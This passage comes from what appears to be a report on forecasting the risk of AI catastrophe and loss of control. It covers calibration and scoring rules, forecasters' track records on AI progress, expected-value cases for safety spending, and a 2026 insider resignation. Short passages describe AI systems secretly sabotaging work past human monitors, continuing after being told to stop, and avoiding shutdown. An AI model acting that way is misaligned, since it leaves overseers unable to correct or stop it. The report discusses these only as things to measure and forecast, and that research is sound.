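Harford sees an advantage in including the smaller losses, because people can observe them and might learn something about larger risks. A run of accurate forecasts about billion-dollar accidents would be a reason to trust the models more on such accidents, but a weaker reason to trust them on a takeover, which may have quite different causes.

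The case for considering the models' forecasts is that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test in July 2026. That doesn't show that these four are as good. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the AI systems that match top human forecasters are usually specialised, and general-purpose models are about six months behind them. Kauk's worry about models that share their mistakes applies here too, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all four, so using four models may add little to using one.

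The institute also asks the models how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. Each model forecasts how the best AI system will score on an index of capabilities in six months, then estimates the risk assuming a score to which it assigns only a 25% chance of being beaten. On that assumption, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

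Alexander suggests caution about that factor because AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to expected the models to improve gradually but thought they were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

Even a perfect conditional forecast wouldn't show what causes the risk. Higher scores might accompany greater danger because capable systems are dangerous, or because a race between companies produces both higher scores and careless work. In the second case, holding scores down without ending the race might do little to reduce the danger. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study whether AI forecasters can tell such cases apart. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

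## Checking calibration when the outcome cannot be scored

Nobody can rerun this century to see how often humans lose control of AI. Weather forecasters learn how good they are because they forecast every day and then see whether it rains. People who estimate the chance of losing control of AI get no such feedback, for several reasons.

A permanent loss of control can happen only once, and a single outcome hardly tests calibration. Suppose one person gives a 5% chance of losing control by 2100 and another gives 20%. If humans are still in control in 2100, the first person gave that outcome 95% and the second gave it 80%. A reader who had trusted them equally should then shift only slightly toward the first person, from an even split to 54% and 46%.

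A score that arrives in 2100 also can't help anyone decide what to do now, and waiting for part of the period helps little. If the second person's 20% comes from a constant yearly risk, the chance of losing control in the first ten years is about 3%, so both people expect ten years without a loss of control.

A forecaster who will receive a score only if people survive gets the best score by giving extinction a 0% chance, whatever they believe. This problem is less severe for a loss of control that leaves people alive to score the forecast.

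Ordinary track records also barely test very small probabilities. A forecaster with 200 graded forecasts might have said 1% in ten of them. If 1% was right each time, there was still a 90% chance that none of the ten events would happen. If the true chance was one in a million, it was almost certain that none would, so the track record will usually look the same in both cases.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nobody can show a model of catastrophic risk is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but people build these models to avoid those outcomes.

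### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor think the problem with small probabilities is much worse than a shortage of data. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, and G does too unless it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%.

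F is the better forecaster, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that F's average score beats G's with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "empirically undetectable".

Their figures can be checked in three steps. The first is to find the average gap between the two forecasters' scores. Call G's floor ε, which is 0.01 here. F and G differ only when the true probability *p* is below ε, which happens on 1% of questions. On those questions, G's expected Brier score is worse by (ε − *p*)². Averaged over all questions, the gap is

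∫₀^ε (ε − *p*)² d*p* = ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033.

For the logarithmic score, G's expected loss on one of these questions is

*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)),

and the average over all questions is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

Luck makes even F's scores vary, because unlikely events sometimes happen. The variance of a single score is 0.25 under the logarithmic rule and about 0.039 under the Brier rule. If F and G answer separate sets of *N* questions, luck affects both averages, so the variance of the difference between them is twice the variance of a single score, divided by *N*.

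Finally, for a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the gap has to be 1.645 times the standard deviation of that difference. This gives

*N* = 1.645² × 2 × variance ÷ gap².

The required number of questions, *N*, is about 2 billion for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor left out the constants and worked out only that *N* grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. Their estimate of a trillion for the Brier score is about right, but their estimate of a hundred million for the logarithmic score is about 20 times too low, so on their own assumptions their case is even stronger than they thought.

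But they assume that F and G answer different questions, and almost all of the luck comes from that assumption. If both forecasters answer the same questions, they give identical answers 99% of the time and get identical scores, so luck on those questions cancels out. What remains is the variance of the difference on a shared question, which is about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score. The formula becomes

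*N* = 1.645² × variance of the difference ÷ gap².

| Scoring rule | Narayanan and Kapoor's figure | Different questions, constants included | Shared questions | Shared questions, all with true probabilities below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 million | 2 billion | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| Brier | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 80,000 | 800 |

The last column is the one that matters for designing a test, because the other 99% of questions don't test G's floor. The figures are rough because they depend on the few events that would happen, only about five of the 1,100. But a simple count gives a similar result. G would say 1% on all 1,100 questions and so expect 11 events. If only five happened, people would have good reason to suspect G of exaggerating.

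Gross exaggeration is even easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how anyone could choose between a forecaster who puts AI risk at 1% and one who puts it at one in a million. Suppose each habitually gives that same figure to unlikely events, and both answer the same 300 independent questions about such events. If none of the events happens, that result was almost certain on the second forecaster's figures but had only a 5% chance on the first's.

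*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found this kind of bias in over 300,000 prices on Kalshi, an American prediction market where a contract pays $1 if an event happens. Kalshi resembles G because its lowest price is 1 cent. About 106,000 of the prices were between 1 and 10 cents, and people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Ignoring fees, a loss of that size on a 5-cent contract means that the event happens about 2% of the time. The bias was clear enough to detect, although these are market prices rather than one person's forecasts, and many of the contracts concerned the same events, so the prices aren't 300,000 independent tests.

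It is therefore wrong to claim that poor calibration on rare events is "undetectable" in general. A patient person could answer 1,100 questions about unlikely events, and an AI forecaster could do it easily. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument that such a record wouldn't transfer to AI risk, for the same reason that they reject every reference class for it. Someone who accurately estimates the chances of unlikely Oscar winners may have no idea how likely an AI takeover is. Calibration on AI takeover can't be tested directly either, because nobody can write 1,100 independent questions about losing control of AI and wait for the answers.

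### Do scoring rules reward exaggeration?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push estimates of small risks upwards. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to something that never happens gets almost no penalty. They conclude that it is rational for a forecaster with a wide range of estimates to report the higher end.

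This conflicts with the fact that the Brier and logarithmic rules are both "proper", meaning that honest forecasts earn the best expected score. Being unsure of the probability doesn't change that. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk of some disaster is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The overall probability of disaster is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%.

| Figure the forecaster reports | Expected logarithmic score |
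|---|---|
| 0.1%, the median of the range | −0.076 |
| 1.09%, the mean | −0.060 |
| 10%, the top of the range | −0.129 |

Scores closer to zero are better, so the mean scores best and the top of the range scores worst. The infinite penalty is a reason never to forecast 0% without being certain, but it doesn't justify forecasting 10%.

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that proper rules reward reporting the mean, and they suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively call a true belief. The mean is 11 times the median in this example, so the choice matters a lot. But the mean is also the figure to use in a decision, as the example of the 900 planets showed, so a rule that rewards reporting it doesn't inflate the estimate.

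Forecasters may still overstate small risks for reasons unrelated to scoring. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites many experiments in which people overestimated rare events. One proposed cause is that probabilities can't go below zero. Someone whose true estimate is 1% can err downwards by at most one percentage point but upwards by many, so careless answers tend to average more than 1%. This is a fair reason to suspect that hurried survey answers about AI are too high, but a weaker reason to suspect the estimates of forecasters who spent 80 hours on the question.

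### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe yet, but people have scored many forecasts of how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups scored poorly, with logarithmic scores of −3.77 for the superforecasters and −2.45 for the experts.

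Participants also forecast AI's scores on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across these tests and the olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. Multiplying each group's four probabilities favors the experts by a factor of 65. However, the four results are not independent, because they all reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. The olympiad alone favors the experts by a factor of 3.7, and the real strength of the evidence is probably much closer to that.

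The experts' advantage disappears on a wider set of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had resolved and found that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. Experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters in green technology too, but there it made their forecasts less accurate. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters said $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

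Most forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after the tournament. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

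Even short-term forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a survey that opened in April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

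A different group did better on the same kind of question. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of whom worked in or studied AI and expected it to outperform people at every task within 15 years.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
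| Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the tests but much less accurate about how the world would respond. They expected half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from medium to high for the danger that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

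Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd, Lifland and Kokotajlo were all grading their own work, so they could have been generous in choosing what to count. But all of them reported embarrassing misses, and most of the numbers they used are public.

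### What skill on progress shows about control

The chance of losing control of powerful AI is the chance that somebody builds it multiplied by the chance of losing control if they do. A good record of forecasting AI progress is evidence about the first number. Suppose a sceptic gave powerful AI a 20% chance of being built by 2050 and a 5% chance of escaping control if built, for a total of 1%. After a run of forecasts that underestimated the speed of progress, the sceptic raises the 20% to 80%, and the total becomes 4%. Further surprises about the speed of progress can't push the total above 5% unless they also change the sceptic's mind about control.

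The same limit applies to the superforecasters of 2022. Even when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, they put the risk of extinction by 2100 at only 1%, compared with the experts' 6%. We can't infer from the superforecasters' error about the olympiad which group was right about what a superhuman system would do.

Speed has some bearing on control because, as the expert panel argued, rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. A forecaster who accepts this and has underestimated the pace of AI progress should raise both numbers, though benchmark results can't show how much to raise the second.

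It would help if the people who forecast well on short-range questions also agreed about the long-range risk. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for this in the tournament and found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of risk by 2100. This isn't strong evidence that no link exists, because the tournament had only 38 questions to score, many about slow trends or events that were never likely, so the scores probably don't separate good forecasters from lucky ones well. But for now, nobody can use the scores to decide whose estimates of long-range risk to trust.

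A reader who ignored this and used the olympiad result to reweight the two groups would still change their estimate only a little. If they had trusted the groups equally, they would now give the experts 79% of the weight, because 3.7 to 1 is about 79 to 21. Their weighted average of the tournament's extinction figures, 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the other group, would rise from 1.7% to 2.4%.

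One prediction that Epoch AI reviewed is more closely related to control. Forecasters gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would raise its "model autonomy" rating from low to medium, and it did. The rating covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown. But OpenAI rates its own models and can change the categories, as it did when it dropped persuasion during the year. A higher rating also shows only that a model has become better at something dangerous, and doesn't show whether people could still stop it.

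### Twenty-five years of political forecasts

All these results cover a few years at most. The best evidence on longer forecasts comes from two exercises that Philip Tetlock ran in 1988 and 1997. He asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Once the 25 years were up, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

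The table uses a measure from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), of how well forecasters told the cases apart. It is the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to a case where it didn't. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
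| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, specialists and others | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons forecast 25 years ahead almost as accurately as five years ahead. On average, they gave North Korea a 72% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons and Taiwan a 1% chance, while other forecasters gave 52% and 7%. Specialists on borders were no more accurate than other forecasters.

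The difference probably exists because nuclear weapons have known requirements. A country needs certain materials, skills and money, and leaders who think the bomb is worth the sanctions, whereas borders change for many reasons specific to each case. Tetlock and colleagues adopt the term "causal regularity" for this distinction. Loss of control over AI seems more like a border change, because people still dispute what it would require and have no past cases to check, while arms control specialists in 1988 could study countries that had already built nuclear weapons.

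These results may also overstate how accurate long-range forecasting is. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of doing well, and only three countries changed their nuclear status. Only 15 of the 47 participants in the two exercises counted as nuclear specialists. Forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. About 65% of all answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can tell a 3% risk from a 0.1% risk, which is what superforecasters and AI experts disagree about.

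In 1997 the forecasters also gave the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Nuclear weapon used within | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used one, so the specialists have better scores for the first 25 years. But the two groups gave nearly the same forecasts for 50 and 100 years, so those scores don't help anyone choose a figure for 2097.

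The specialists' lead was also fragile. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, raising the specialists' average Brier score on these questions from 0.01 to 0.85 and the others' from 0.06 to 0.73. Whoever gives the lowest probability to a disaster scores best until it happens. Each year without an AI catastrophe will likewise improve AI sceptics' scores on catastrophe questions relative to other forecasters', whether or not the sceptics are right.

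Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for extreme risks because it severely penalizes a near-zero forecast when the event occurs. It is the right choice for a disaster with survivors who can score the forecasts, such as an AI accident that kills a thousand people.

Older forecasts can't add much to this evidence. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes how hard they are to grade, partly because they are loosely worded. One forecast from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, a few per cent above the actual figure. Without a stated margin or probability, nobody can decide whether that counts as accurate.

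### Shorter-range indicators

One partial remedy is to forecast nearer events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Narayanan and Kapoor also support this kind of forecasting, because milestones are neither unique nor rare and a good record on them is evidence of skill.

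Milestones that matter are hard to find. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters give a 96% chance that machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think it means little, because the question measures intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

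For control, better indicators would measure people's ability to correct and stop AI systems. Forecasters could predict what share of leading models will continue a task after being told to stop in a standard test next year, or how long a large company will take to withdraw a faulty system from all its customers. A few dozen such questions a year would soon produce a useful record, but it would only measure how well people predict the indicators. Someone would still have to judge how strongly each indicator is linked to a loss of control decades later, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the extension to long horizons an open problem.

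### Smaller harms of the same kind

Another approach is to test parts of the estimate. Jackson and colleagues suggest using randomised trials, such as studies of how much an AI model helps novice hackers. Researchers can write down what their risk model predicts for that step, run the trial and compare the result with the prediction. An equivalent for control would be to estimate how often human monitors catch an AI system that is secretly sabotaging its work, and then stage a few hundred attempts. Suppose the forecaster said monitors would catch 95% and they catch 70%. The chance of a missed attempt is then six times what the forecaster thought, and every estimate that relied on the 95% figure has to change.

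Real accidents can also help check forecasts. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied about a 31% chance that by 2035 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If someone gives that event a 5% chance, people can test the disagreement within a decade. If the event happens, the panel's median probability for it will have been about six times as high as that person's.

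Harms are less closely linked to a takeover when they are smaller or have a different cause. A trading system that loses $100 billion through a programming error would count, but it would show little about systems that resist correction on purpose. Questions about small harms are most useful when they specify the cause, for example by counting only incidents in which an AI system kept acting after someone with authority tried to stop it.

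### Consistency checks

Forecasters can also check whether their own forecasts for different periods are consistent. In Tetlock's exercises, the specialists on nuclear weapons gave the most consistent 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts and were also the most accurate. If each period has the same, independent risk *f*, the total risk over *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 20% chance within five years then implies 36% within ten years and 67% within 25. Most people who gave 10% or higher for the shortest period raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than this formula requires.

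The same arithmetic can expose hidden assumptions about AI. The four AI models in the Forecasting Research Institute's weekly forecast put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Those figures imply a risk of about 0.29% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.14% a year after that. The yearly risk could reasonably halve after 2050, perhaps because people will have learned to manage AI by then, but anyone who adopts these figures should ask whether they believe it will roughly halve.

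As a related check, Jackson and colleagues recommend varying each input to see how far the result moves. If doubling one number barely changes the result, nobody needs to argue about that number. These checks catch careless forecasters, but a person can pass them all and still be wrong about AI.

### Recorded updates

Another test is how people revise their estimates. Consistent forecasters can't expect their own forecasts to rise or fall, so a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that someone is reacting too slowly to new evidence.

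The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect repeated forecasts from the same panel. In 2025 and again nine months later, it asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level eight is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A single rise doesn't show that the panel is poorly calibrated, since news moves even well-calibrated forecasts up or down. If the average rises again in each of the next five surveys, the panel will appear to be reacting too slowly to news.

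A forecast can also move too much. If a consistent forecaster starts at probability *p*, the squared changes over the forecast's lifetime should add up to no more than *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is 0.09 for a 10% forecast. If someone goes from 10% to 30% after an alarming news story and later returns to 10%, the squared changes already total 0.08, and a second round trip would bring the total to 0.16. A forecaster may exceed the limit once by chance, but one who does so regularly is overreacting to the news.

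Jackson and colleagues advise writing down the assumptions behind each estimate and revisiting the estimate when an assumption fails or something important happens, such as the release of a much more capable model. Dated records would let others check whether a forecaster changed their mind for the reasons they had given in advance. This only works if the estimates answer the same question, so Hinton's 10% for extinction within a decade and his 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years can't be compared to see whether he changed his mind.

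## Arguing for urgent action from a small chance of catastrophe

Nobody can yet show whether 1% or 20% is the better estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. Many people think the case for acting now is strong anyway, because even the lower figure is alarming when everyone's life is at stake. Their argument has four premises:

1. The probability of catastrophe is at least *p*.
2. The loss, *L*, would be vast.
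3. A particular action would lower the probability by some amount, Δ*p*.
4. The cost of the action, *C*, is smaller than the expected gain.

The fourth premise is an inequality:

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*.

The probability of catastrophe, *p*, matters here only because it is the upper limit on Δ*p*, the amount by which an action could reduce that probability. Yet people who make this argument in public usually concentrate on *p* and the size of the loss, *L*. They go straight from "a 10% chance that everyone dies" to a ban or a research programme, without arguing for any value of Δ*p*.

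People who agree on *p* can still disagree widely about Δ*p*, which depends on who acts. The economist Charles Jones, interviewed by Gilson (2026), compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company reasons that the others will keep racing whatever it does, so it may as well race too. If that's right, a company that stops alone barely lowers the risk, while an agreement that binds all of them might lower it a lot.

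Most worked examples use extinction because deaths are easy to count. If everyone survived but lived under machines they couldn't correct, the death count would be zero. Applying the argument to loss of control therefore requires putting a value on control itself, which few people have tried to do.

### Eight million expected lives

The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives a short version of the argument. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then left mathematical research for AI safety, had asked him to advise a new institute where mathematicians would work on the problem. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the sum is

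0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million.

This is an average over possible futures. The mathematicians' work makes no difference in 999 out of 1,000 of them and saves everybody in the other one.

The calculation treats 0.1% as a tenth of a percentage point. If the work instead removes 0.1% of a 10% risk, the risk falls by only 0.01 percentage points. The work could also do harm. A better theory of AI might help companies build more powerful systems, or a company might release a system too early because of a proof that it is safe in one narrow respect.

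| Effect on the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Falls by 0.1 percentage points | 8.2 million |
| Falls by 0.01 points | 820,000 |
| Falls by one in a million | 8,200 |
| 60% chance that it falls by 0.1 points, 40% chance that it rises by 0.1 | 1.64 million |
| 60% chance that it falls by 0.1 points, 40% chance that it rises by 0.2 | −1.64 million |

Even the third row would be a very good return on a small institute. The last two rows are more troubling, because a modest change in one guess turns 1.64 million expected lives saved into 1.64 million lost. Multiplying by eight billion makes a small benefit or a small harm look enormous. Someone who uses the argument therefore needs good reasons, apart from the size of *L*, to think that the action helps more than it hurts.

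Gowers's claim is conditional, and he doesn't estimate how likely the institute is to achieve such a cut. He reports Tsimerman's own view that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more, especially in the short term. Gowers also says he is too uncertain to recommend any particular position on the risk. He had put off reading about it because he was afraid it might leave him with obligations to other people. He asks whether he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years.

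### What Jones would spend

Economists have tried to estimate every term in the inequality. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which US agencies typically value a life when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than US annual output per person. He points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid pandemic to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it threatened, though he doesn't claim that they chose the right amount.

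His model has a single moment of danger, ten years away. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter of the risk. People in the model care only about their own lives, not about future generations.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
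| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation, as large as the present one | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn values, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs, it was zero because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

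The baseline figure does not satisfy the inequality. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so 15.8% of that for ten years comes to about $88,000. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones seems to have compared the cost of one year's spending with the effect of ten years' spending. If the cost covers all ten years and his other assumptions stay the same, the best amount to spend is zero for a 1% risk and 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk.

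A 1% risk can still justify large sums if spending reduces risk more effectively than Jones assumed. If spending a year's GDP would remove 99% of the removable risk instead of half, the corrected model supports spending about 2% of GDP a year. The answer again depends heavily on Δ*p*, and nobody has good data on how much a trillion dollars would reduce the risk.

Smaller sums are much easier to justify. At $10 million per life, the lives of all 340 million or so Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A $1 billion programme is therefore worth its cost to them if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in 3.4 million. The first billion would also probably go to the most promising projects, whereas Jones's formula makes the first dollar only slightly more productive than the next.

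### How much risk growth is worth

Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether a benevolent planner should allow it. Without an AI takeover, consumption in their model grows at 1.75% a year and AI poses no extinction risk. With a takeover, either everyone dies at once or the economy grows at around 30% a year forever.

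The planner compares total well-being in the two cases, counting each year's well-being for less the further off it is. If *W*₀ is the total without a takeover and *W*₁ the total with a successful one, the planner accepts a risk of extinction up to

1 − *W*₀/*W*₁.

The result then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure as relative risk aversion. When it is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but when it is above 1, no amount of wealth can raise well-being past a fixed limit. The table uses 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year.

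| Relative risk aversion | Largest extinction risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which fits most studies of how individuals behave. (One sentence in their paper misprints the resulting 0.28% as 0.0028%.) With that value, people today are already so close to the ceiling that explosive growth adds less than a third of one per cent to total well-being, too little to justify risking everything. But lowering the value to 1 raises the acceptable risk about 160-fold. Growiec and Prettner warn that the same number also governs how people spread consumption over their lives, and that it may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat the risk of extinction.

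They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to be safe if nobody could stop AI. With risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because people who give up seven-eighths of an income that grows by 30% a year are only about seven years behind where they would have been. To avoid a 1% risk at the takeover and another 1% risk fifty years later, the planner would give up about 25%.

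These payments are for complete safety, which no available measure can provide. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, citing an estimate of about $50 million worldwide in 2020. They may well be right, but willingness to pay for a perfect remedy doesn't show that the available remedies are worth their price.

AI takes over even in their good outcome, because they think human decisions would slow the economy too much for explosive growth. In this report's terms, both outcomes of the gamble are a permanent end to human control. The planner accepts the better one because the machines look after people.

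### The cost of waiting

Delaying AI can also lead to more deaths. Jones describes his earlier work on whether to accept a one-time risk of extinction in return for faster growth. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. The value of extra years of life falls more slowly than the value of extra consumption, so the ceiling on well-being matters less.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, each year of delay would cost about 30 million lives. To save as many, a one-year pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by

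30 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.37 percentage points.

On these figures, a ten-year pause would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 3.7 percentage points to be justified. A pause can't lower the risk by more than *p*, the total risk, so someone who puts *p* at 1% can't justify it even if it would remove the risk entirely. Someone who puts *p* at 10% can justify it if it would remove more than about a third of the risk.

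Halving the death rate is a generous assumption. If AI prevented only one death in twenty, the one-year pause would need to lower the risk by only 0.04 percentage points. Many of the people who die each year are old, whereas extinction would also kill every child and prevent all later generations from being born. However, a pause might push development towards less careful companies or countries, in which case it would cause deaths without lowering the risk.

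AI might also protect people from other causes of extinction, such as engineered pandemics. Growiec and Prettner accept that this would be a reason to build it, but they think the risks it could remove are far smaller than the one it would add. If natural dangers were the only threat, humanity would probably survive for at least another few hundred thousand years. They also note that AI could make pandemics and nuclear war more likely.

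### September 2026

In September 2026 millions of people encountered the argument from a small probability for the first time, mostly without the other terms of the inequality. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September, saying he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but not fake. He said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

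According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon also wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people sounded calmer in the press than in private. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He therefore no longer gained from a higher valuation.

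Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, backed Coxon with the figure of ">10% within the next decade", and Paul Christiano gave his conditional warning about superintelligence the same week. Coverage tended to blur the differences between the three warnings. Coxon said "could" and gave a deadline about four years away, while Hubinger gave a probability over ten years. Christiano gave neither a probability nor a date, and only his warning focused mainly on loss of control.

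Insiders had said similar things before. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety since 2023, and says Hubinger's public support helped set it apart.

Insiders may use 10% as shorthand for deep uncertainty. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) complains that most people, including journalists, will instead take 10% from Anthropic's alignment lead as an expert estimate, even though no field has a record of making such predictions. The technology writer Cal Newport went further, titling his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Axios reported that many others read the post as a blunder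 or an attempt to advertise through fear, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

Hubinger's job makes him an expert on whether Anthropic knows how to align superintelligence, though not, as Gold rightly says, on extinction. In the same exchange, Hubinger said that the company had no plan for this alignment yet and was not clearly on track to have one. That statement contains no probability and can be understood without a special theory of belief. It is also more useful to a government than the 10% figure, because a government could require a company to have such a plan before going further.

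### "Even 1%" and "more than 10%"

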